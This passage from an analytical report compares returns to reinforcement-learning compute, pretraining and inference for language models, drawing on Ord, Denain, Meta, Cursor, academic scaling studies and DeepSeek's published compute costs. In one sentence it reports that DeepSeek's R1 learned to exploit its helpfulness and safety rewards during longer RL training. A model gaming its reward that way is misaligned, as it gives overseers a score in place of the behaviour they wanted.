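Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model improves more than how far it improves on the tasks it practices. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, improved language models in thousands of areas that nobody had targeted. If he is right, an exchange rate based on mathematics and coding tests overstates what RL adds elsewhere.

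However, the information argument alone cannot explain the flatter slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie four orders of magnitude to the right but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if that ratio grew during training.

A given gain in accuracy could take more compute if attempts get longer during training, as a commenter on Ord's article pointed out. Suppose the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so taking 10 times as many steps requires about 100 times the compute. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, a given gain requires twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

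DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model shows roughly this pattern, with attempts growing from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 steps. By those figures, a tenfold increase in steps, from 800 to 8,000, multiplied the total number of tokens by about 50. This explanation leaves more room for improvement than a fixed shortage of information would, because a developer can reward a model for keeping its attempts short.

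### Denain's reply

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Denain objected to Ord's estimate on the grounds that the o1 axes have no numbers, the charts have few points, and slopes often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The version of the chart with relative numbers resolves the first objection. The other two remain, although the o3 curve makes it less likely that the slope was a chance result of having few points.

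Denain puts more weight on progress since o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then. He cites the ScaleRL experiments, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of a common one, though at much lower compute. If the RL slope doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, 100 times more RL would match 100 times more inference. Ord's millionfold increase would then become a thousandfold one.

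Denain also argues that RL lets models do tasks that no amount of inference let them do before, including many of the software and research tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to test agents. Suppose a model's accuracy levels off at 40 percent however long it reasons, and further RL raises that limit to 60 percent. The old model cannot reach accuracies between 40 and 60 percent with any amount of inference, so there is no exchange rate between RL and inference in that range. Ord's charts cover a range in which longer reasoning still helped, so they could not have shown such a limit.

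He still accepts much of Ord's argument. He agrees that increasing inference often seems more efficient than increasing RL for tasks that a model can already do with enough inference. He also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs, so developers have to pay for both the RL and the longer outputs. He adds that returns to inference may be even better than Ord estimates, because the estimate mostly leaves out methods such as picking the best of many answers. The o1 results suggest that such methods improved performance much less than longer reasoning did for each order of magnitude of compute, but developers can add them after longer reasoning stops helping.

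Ord's ratio of two is therefore still a reasonable estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 on competition mathematics, but it may be out of date for current methods. Whether or not the ratio is right, increasing RL compute tenfold from parity with pretraining multiplies total training compute by 5.5. The millionfold figure is too uncertain to use for comparing developers.

### Training curves from 2026

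In 2026, several companies have described the effects of more RL, but none appears to have published a new pair of charts like those for o1, with the same score plotted against RL compute in one and inference compute in the other, on numbered axes. The new results show that RL still improves models, but they don't give an updated exchange rate.

The closest equivalent is a chart in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Accuracy on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, measured both on single attempts and by whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. But the axis shows steps rather than compute, and the compute per step depends on how long the attempts are.

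Meta penalized the model for long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. RL can therefore teach a model to make use of more inference compute, and can also reduce the amount it needs for a given result.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has devoted a larger share of training compute to RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports 20 times more RL than for its first coding model, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training took more compute than pretraining, and scores on Cursor's own coding benchmark kept rising. If post-training was almost all RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, RL had started at about a twentieth of pretraining compute, and the 20-fold increase slightly less than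 doubled total training compute. By Ord's arithmetic, scaling RL is still worthwhile in this range.

According to *Model Drop* (2026), 85 percent of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own training, which would be nearly six times as much as the original pretraining. That share includes further pretraining on code, so the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is lower. Cursor's costs also differed from a leading laboratory's because it built on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained and released, and so did not have to pay for the base model.

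Composer 2's average score and its best score among several attempts both improved during RL, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was finding correct solutions it could not reach before, not just choosing more reliably among familiar ones. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, however, the larger models' success rate over 16 attempts barely rose.

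A newer model can get a better best-of-several score even if the older model could have solved the extra tasks with more attempts. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 to 10 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 15 to 81 percent. The older model would also reach about 81 percent with 165 attempts. Ruling out that possibility would require far more attempts with the older model.

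In a test described in the same report, Cursor gave a smaller open model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then the same RL run. The better a version predicted code before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps, which fits the chess experiments.

Cursor has also found a way to get more than one bit from an attempt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that when an attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, a single final score does little to show which decision was wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that does not exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens, and training moves the model toward producing those probabilities without the hint. This gives a signal for many individual tokens, so the information argument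 is weaker for mistakes that hints can address.

These models changed in other ways besides using more compute. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, partly because the model had begun to solve most of its existing ones. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and also made the training environments more varied. SemiAnalysis argued in January 2026 that the major recent gains in capability were coming from more RL compute. That may be true, but when tasks and methods change along with compute, the results can't show how much the extra compute contributed.

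### A leader that puts its surplus into RL

Followers could match a leader's RL while RL was a small part of training. If a leader uses 1 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match that RL with 10 percent of its own pretraining compute. Once the leader's RL equals its pretraining, the same follower would need ten times its entire pretraining compute. The leader's extra chips then give it an advantage in RL that the follower cannot remove by reallocating its own compute, but on Ord's estimate each further tenfold increase in RL compute adds little capability.

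Suppose the follower has 10 units of training compute and uses 8 for pretraining and 2 for RL. The leader has 100 units, pretrains an equally good base model with 8, and puts the other 92 into RL. If three orders of magnitude of RL compute are worth one of pretraining, the leader's 46-fold advantage in RL is equivalent to only about 3.6 times as much pretraining. If the leader instead kept the follower's proportions, with 80 units for pretraining and 20 for RL, its total advantage would be equivalent to about 21 times as much. If better methods have doubled the leader's gain from each order of magnitude of RL compute, the advantage from spending 92 units on RL rises to about 13 times, but keeping the follower's proportions is still better, at about 46 times.

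If a 100-fold increase in RL compute improves performance as much as a 10-fold increase in inference compute, the follower could offset the leader's 46-fold advantage in RL by writing about 7 times as many tokens per answer. With a tenth of the leader's inference compute, it could then answer about 1/68 as many questions as the leader at the same level. That might be enough for a few important research problems but not for a large business.

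A leader may still have good reason to put its surplus compute into RL if it has run short of useful text for pretraining or wants its model to do work that pretraining does not teach. If the extra RL makes new tasks possible, as Denain argues, longer answers from the follower's model will not make up for it on those tasks. The leader's advantage there could be much larger than the exchange rate implies until the follower trains on similar tasks.

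## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning compute

A company's chart mixes the gain from extra RL compute with the effects of new training tasks, better methods and stronger base models. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by training many models and changing one thing at a time. Their experiments use much less compute than training a frontier model does, but the researchers publish their methods and put numbers on the axes of their charts.

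### A curve with a ceiling

The largest of these studies is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and measured the model's pass@1 on them every 100 steps.

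They fitted the results with an S-curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

*R* is the success rate after *C* GPU-hours of RL, and *R*₀ is the rate before RL. *A* is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of the available gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the available gain takes 81^(1/*B*) times as much compute. For ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, *B* was 1.92, so most of the gain came within a tenfold increase in compute.

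They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the rest. This was a fairly easy test because, by the fitted curve, the model had already made 93 percent of the available gain at 50,000 hours and reached only 98 percent at 100,000. In a harder test on a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and correctly predicted the results up to 45,000, while the model went from about 90 to 98 percent of the available gain.

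The tests do show that the predicted ceiling depends on the type of curve. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, in which the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. A power law fitted to the 8-billion-parameter model's results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, with the ceiling estimated from the data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The model leveled off near 65 percent. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74 percent, while the S-curve gave 64.5 percent from either starting point.

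### What raises the ceiling and what only speeds up training

The table shows the fitted curves for several versions of the recipe. The last column applies the formula above to each value of *B*.

| Version | Ceiling | Midpoint, in GPU-hours | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61% | 2,542 | 10 times |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 10 times |
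| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 13 times |
| Larger model | 71% | 4,242 | 14 times |
| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 59.5% | 2,896 | 9 times |
| Mathematics and code together, code score | 61.5% | 1,675 | 56 times |

Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other, so longer attempts and larger batches probably raised the ceiling. They also more than quadrupled the GPU-hours needed to reach the midpoint. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the version with short attempts had achieved 97 percent of its available gain, compared with 66 percent for the version with long attempts. A developer with little compute could therefore conclude that long attempts are a mistake. If the finished model has to write longer answers to reach the higher ceiling, each answer will also require more inference compute.

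The last two rows come from a single run. Most of the gain in mathematics came within one order of magnitude of compute, while the gain in code was spread over nearly two. At any stage of that run, a tenfold increase in RL compute would have been equivalent to different amounts of pretraining for mathematics and for code.

Some changes to the method also raised the ceiling. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disturbs training. Using higher numerical precision for the last step of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Replacing a popular update formula with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to normalize the scores or average over attempts, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

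This distinction depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, nearly every version reached the same ceiling to within two points, and the versions differed mainly in speed. The extra precision had added nine points to the earlier recipe, but removing it from the finished one hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because another fix had made it less necessary.

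Some methods stop working beyond a certain amount of compute. A recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many attempts ran past the length limit. A follower with such a recipe would gain nothing from more chips until it fixed the recipe. Khatri and colleagues have published a recipe that works at 100,000 GPU-hours, so followers can at least start from that.

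### Larger models gain more from the same RL

The larger model in the table is Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 16 expert networks that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with about a sixth of the RL compute. Its ceiling was also higher, at 71 percent against 64.5 percent for the smaller model's best runs. If the fitted ceilings are right, no amount of RL with this recipe would bring the smaller model to 70 percent, so at that level there is no exchange rate between RL compute and whatever made Scout better. Scout also differs from the smaller model in design, so the factor of six does not measure the effect of pretraining compute alone.

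Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models that differ less. They applied RL to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which share a design and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. For each model, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. The slope of that line was steeper for larger models, following the formula

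*k* = *K* / (1 + *N*₀/*N*),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *K* is the steepest possible slope. A model with *N*₀ parameters has half the maximum slope, one with three times as many has three quarters, and one with nine times as many has 90 percent. Beyond 32 billion parameters, the improvement became small. The 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion-parameter one at low compute, because each training step takes less compute with a smaller model. Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same pattern but scored lower, with about 50 percent for the largest, compared with 59 percent for the largest Qwen model.

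The straight lines in this study have no ceiling below a perfect score, unlike the curves of Khatri and colleagues. But the lines cover only part of each model's possible training, so they do not rule out a lower ceiling. The gains were also narrow. RL on mathematics only marginally improved performance in code and science, and it made the larger models worse at a set of logic puzzles.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

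None of these experiments varied how long a model had been pretrained. Shen and colleagues did this with chess, where small models can learn enough to be worth testing. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from 2022, with each move written as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning about puzzles and trained them further on puzzles with RL. For the RL experiments, they chose four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started from models at 8 to 11 levels of pretraining compute per size. Thirty-six of the resulting runs went into a joint law:

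*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*ref).

Here *R* is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, *C* is RL compute, and *C*ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the score at the reference amount and depends only on *L*, the pretrained model's error in predicting moves in human games. The second term adds or subtracts *g* points for each order of magnitude of RL compute above or below the reference. The value of *g* depends on the number of parameters *N* and pretraining tokens *T*.

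Better pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes further RL more effective. By the fitted curve, lowering *L* from 0.55 to 0.50 raises pass@1 at the reference amount of RL from about 14 to 24 percent. Ten times more pretraining data added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each order of magnitude of RL, and ten times more parameters added between 0.4 and 1.4. A model that gained 4 points per order of magnitude of RL would gain nearly 6 after pretraining on ten times as much data.

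For runs that the researchers left out of the fit, the law's predictions were accurate to within about two percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest size, the typical error rose to nearly five points. The first term is more reliable than the second, because the slopes varied from run to run in ways that data and model size do not explain.

Shen and colleagues also estimated the ceiling, but only for the 20-million-parameter models, because the others had not trained long enough to approach one. Across ten runs with the same RL method but different amounts of pretraining, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12 to 47 percent, and the pretraining error predicted it well.

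### The best share for RL

A developer can use the joint law to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues compared about 400 splits for each model size and budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20 percent of compute at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28 percent at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. The measured runs showed the same trend. At very small budgets, a weak model learned so little from RL that more pretraining was a better use of compute.

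These shares imply exchange rates, because the best ratio of pretraining compute to RL compute equals the number of orders of magnitude of RL compute that are worth one order of magnitude of pretraining compute. An RL share of 20 percent gives a rate of 4, and 28 percent gives about 2.6. Ord's estimate of about 3 for reasoning models lies between them.

The agreement may be a coincidence. The chess study's largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Extra data also reduced prediction error faster in chess than it does in ordinary text, which could make pretraining look more valuable. The shares are imprecise because many other splits would have scored almost as well as the best one, but the whole range of nearly best splits moved toward RL as compute grew. The shares also apply only to pass@1. A developer who cared about pass@16 would want less RL, because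 extra pretraining often improved that score more.

A smaller experiment tested whether the pattern extends to language. Shen and colleagues pretrained one model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions along the way, starting at 10 billion tokens. They gave each version the same fine-tuning and then up to 3,000 steps of RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. The slope of that improvement rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. This supports the link between pretraining and the returns to RL, but the experiment used only one model size, so it cannot test the rest of the law. It also gives no best RL share for language models.

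### New abilities or better odds

The value of RL relative to inference depends partly on whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. In the second case, a follower with a good verifier could skip much of the RL and let its model make more attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics and programming, across several model families and RL methods. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models matched or overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce all the trained model's lines of reasoning, and that RL had made some correct ones less likely.

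The nearly flat pass@16 of the larger chess models fits this view, but the probabilities of individual moves changed in more complicated ways. Shen and colleagues tracked the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it often brought a correct move with a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95 percent and the right move almost none, yet RL eventually made the right move the model's first choice. Such gains and losses can offset each other, leaving the average pass@16 flat.

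Larger models show both outcomes too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on 48,000 mathematics problems, and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a set of programming contests, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024.

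The same study compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to that question. The base model might have used those strategies in a larger sample, so this does not prove that RL created them.

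Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. An exchange rate depends less on whether the ability counts as new than on how many attempts RL saves. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the base model needs about 100 times as many attempts to match the trained model. On a problem that the base model solves half the time, RL can at most halve the average number of attempts needed. If RL has suppressed the only strategy that works, even unlimited attempts with the trained model may not help. Yue and colleagues are therefore probably right about many mathematics benchmarks, where the base model already had a reasonable chance on most problems. Their results are less informative about tasks like BoxNet, where a follower that skipped RL would need a very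 large number of attempts to make up for it.

### Dividing compute within RL

The gain from RL compute also depends on how a developer divides it among problems per step, attempts per problem and number of steps. Multiplying these three numbers gives the total number of attempts. With 32 problems per step, a budget of about 2 million attempts allows either 8 attempts per problem for 8,000 steps or 512 attempts per problem for 125 steps.

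In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide reinforcement learning compute. In their main experiments, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of mathematics problems. Before this training, the model succeeded on 30 to 60 percent of its attempts at each problem in the easier set, and on at most about 6 percent in the harder set. On both sets, the best number of attempts per problem rose with total compute and then leveled off. The model improved quickly with few attempts per problem but stopped improving early, while with more attempts it improved slowly at first and reached a higher final level.

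On the easier set, the best number of attempts per problem leveled off at about 512, and even 2,048 attempts did no better. On the harder set, it leveled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave a worse final result than fewer would have. According to the researchers, many attempts at a problem the model cannot yet solve mostly provide no learning signal, while fewer attempts leave compute for more updates on problems where it has started to succeed. With 500 easier problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, because further training overfitted to the small set.

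On the easier set, more attempts per problem mainly increased the share of problems that the model solved on all four tries, while on the harder set they mainly increased the share that it solved at least once in four tries. This fits the chess results, where RL reinforced familiar solutions to easy puzzles and found some unlikely solutions to hard ones.

A developer who scales RL only by adding steps will therefore hit a plateau sooner than one who also raises the number of attempts per problem. The two developers would measure different exchange rates for the same model and tasks. Two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, showed the same general trend, but the best number of attempts differed, so a lagging developer cannot simply copy a leading developer's settings.

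### Straight lines and S-curves

Khatri and colleagues found that performance follows an S-curve as reinforcement learning compute increases. Meta reported a straight line for Muse Spark, and Shen and colleagues used a straight line for chess. These results are compatible because a short stretch of an S-curve is nearly straight.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on the Qwen model, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the straight line predicted scores that were too high. A straight line can therefore fit early results well even when scores are about to level off. Predictions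 were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

Ord's estimate that 10,000 times more RL matches 100 times more inference assumes the RL line keeps its slope over four orders of magnitude. OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 rises steadily over that range. If its scores follow an S-curve from 0 to 100 percent, *B* is only about 0.33, and a rise from 10 to 90 percent would take nearly six orders of magnitude of compute. The equivalent rise in the ScaleRL experiments usually took about one order of magnitude.

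A likely reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues kept the base model, method and problem set fixed throughout each run. OpenAI could introduce new tasks and better methods between o1 and o3, so its chart may connect parts of several curves, each with its own ceiling. If so, a company can keep improving its models with RL for much longer than the ScaleRL curves suggest, but only if it also keeps improving the tasks and methods.

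### RL outside language models

Language models start RL with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied RL without this knowledge by training agents from scratch on two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, which generate new levels automatically. The average game score did not rise smoothly enough to predict, so they compared every pair of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

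The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points per order of magnitude in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with ten times the compute should win about 80 percent of comparisons in the first game and 78 percent in the second. The researchers fitted the lines to budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP and then trained agents with up to 100 times more. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At 10¹⁹, the agents in both games rated about 80 points lower than predicted, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate. The shortfall could be an early sign of a plateau, or the model size and settings for the largest runs may not have been the best.

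Elo ratings have no upper limit, unlike pass rates. Some of the leveling off in other studies may therefore come from measuring pass rates, since a model that solves nearly every test problem has little room to improve. This cannot explain the ScaleRL ceilings of 61 to 71 percent, because many problems remained unsolved.

In Craftax, the larger of two models was ahead at 10¹⁴ FLOP, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon, which brought greater rewards. In their view, a larger network was of little use while the agents were replacing one skill with the other, and the smaller model could play more games with the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law can describe RL in every environment.

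### Why the exchange rate does not stay constant

Suppose a leader and a follower train the same 8-billion-parameter model with the recipe from the 100,000-hour run, and the leader uses ten times as much RL compute. If the follower uses 10,000 GPU-hours and the leader 100,000, the follower reaches 46 percent of the available gain on the fitted curve and the leader 98 percent. If the follower uses 100,000 GPU-hours and the leader a million, the follower reaches 98 percent and the leader almost 100. The first tenfold increase adds about 23 times as much gain as the second. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added the same number of points in both cases, matching it with RL would take about 23 times as many orders of magnitude at the second rate as at the first.

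Better pretraining has the opposite effect because it raises both the slope and the ceiling. In the chess study, the rate improved from 4 orders of magnitude of RL compute per order of magnitude of pretraining compute to about 2.6 as both kinds of compute increased, as they would for a developer training ever larger models. A developer who keeps the same base model and adds only RL should expect the rate to get worse. A rate measured on one model can be a fair approximation for a similar model on similar tasks, over perhaps one order of magnitude of RL compute. Ord's rate of 3 may be reasonable within those limits, but these experiments don't support using it across a thousandfold or millionfold increase.

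A follower that has reached its performance ceiling can catch up with a leader that keeps using the same base model and tasks, even with much less RL compute. If the leader has pretrained a better model, the follower cannot catch up, because more RL with the same method would not raise its ceiling.

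## How DeepSeek divided its compute across the stages

Few developers publish how many chip-hours each stage of training took. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has done so for V3, a language model released in December 2024, and for R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later. US export controls limit the chips DeepSeek can buy, so these figures are the best available record of how a follower short of chips divided its compute. The table combines the hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) with those in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), all for Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market.

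| Model | Stage | GPU-hours | Relative to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 100% |
| V3 | Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.5% |
| V3 | Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero | RL on V3's base model | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| R1 | Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | Training | 41,000 | 1.5% |

### V3 and the $5.6 million

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for a little under two months. This took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule (6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³)). Pretraining accounted for 96 percent of the chip-hours listed for V3, and nearly all the rest went into extending the model's context window to 128,000 tokens.

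The reported hours are low but plausible. They imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a sixth of the H800's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours to train on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, that alone would explain the 11-fold difference in hours. V3 needed few chip-hours mainly because of its design, and the split between pretraining and post-training contributed little.

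The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the total number of GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and because it is based on a rental price, it does not show what DeepSeek paid to build and run its own cluster.

### What R1 added

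DeepSeek first applied RL to V3's base model, the version before any post-training, and called the result R1-Zero. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Simple programs checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran the model's code against tests. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run took 198 hours on 512 chips.

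R1-Zero was good at mathematics but hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one reasoning trace. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces, for which DeepSeek had the model from the second stage answer each question several times and kept only correct answers. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks.
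4. A further 1,700 steps of RL, with rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400, because the model learned to exploit those rewards when training went on longer.

These stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8 percent. They improved instruction following and practical coding much more. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, R1-Zero scored 12.2 percent and R1 scored 53.3 percent.

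The 147,000 hours listed for R1-Zero and R1 together would have been enough for 5.5 percent more pretraining. That would have added 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond if scores rose by about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, as they do on the steep curve that Ho and Berg fitted to OpenAI's models. R1 scored 71.5 percent, 12.4 points more than V3. Some of that gain came from longer answers, but DeepSeek probably had no better use for those hours in early 2025.

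RL's share of compute looks much smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 6,000 tokens, which fits how their length grew during the run, the 10-FLOP rule gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.4 percent of V3's pretraining FLOP, compared with 3.8 percent of its GPU-hours. The rule undercounts FLOP for long texts, but most of the difference probably arises because generating attempts is slow. An analyst who mixes the two units could therefore misjudge RL's share by about a factor of ten. GPU-hours better measure what RL cost DeepSeek, because chips waiting for data cannot do other work.

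### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek first published R1's cost in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The January version gave no cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, R1 itself for $82,000 and the fine-tuning data for $10,000. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* describes 80 hours of training on 512 chips, which covers only the $82,000 for R1 itself.

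Both articles compare the $294,000 with the "much more" than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost to train the company's foundation models. The comparison is misleading because the $294,000 leaves out pretraining. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the base model cost about $6 million more. Adding the published costs of V3's pretraining and its extension to longer texts to the $294,000 gives about $5.9 million for R1, which still excludes research costs.

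The $294,000 also excludes trial runs. DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using Nvidia A100 chips, before training R1-Zero. It says the results gave it the confidence to scale up, but it lists no hours for these runs.

### V3's unlisted teacher

The 5,000 hours for V3's post-training are misleadingly low because V3's cost table leaves out the RL used to train an earlier model in the R1 series. DeepSeek trained V3 on that model's outputs during post-training, to give V3 some of its tendency to check and reconsider its work. DeepSeek does not identify the run that produced the earlier model, so those RL hours may be missing from R1's table too. If the earlier model took as much RL as R1-Zero, including its training would bring V3's post-training to about 106,000 hours, or 4 percent of pretraining instead of 0.2 percent.

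R1 also depended on V3. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, used V3 to judge some of R1's candidate answers, and trained a reward model on preference labels generated by V3. Because the two models share this work, some GPU hours can't be assigned to just one of them.

Comparing R1 with V3 understates the gain from RL, because V3 had already learned from an RL-trained model. Comparing R1-Zero with V3's base model avoids that problem but probably overstates the gain. The base model scored only 15.6 percent on AIME, partly because it had no practice at answering questions, and V3 scored 39.2 percent after its brief post-training. RL was therefore worth between 39 and 62 points on AIME, depending on how much of V3's improvement over its base model came from learning from the RL-trained model.

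The base model also benefited somewhat from OpenAI's models, because the web pages DeepSeek collected for pretraining contained many answers those models had written. DeepSeek acknowledges this but denies including the answers on purpose. It also says the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to reinforce because the pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code.

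### A larger share for RL in V3.2

By December 2025, DeepSeek had concluded that open models did poorly on hard tasks partly because their developers put too little compute into post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of pretraining compute, but elsewhere gives the same figure for RL alone. If the pretraining figure is V3's 2.66 million GPU hours, DeepSeek used at least 266,000 GPU hours, 1.8 times the total for R1-Zero and R1.

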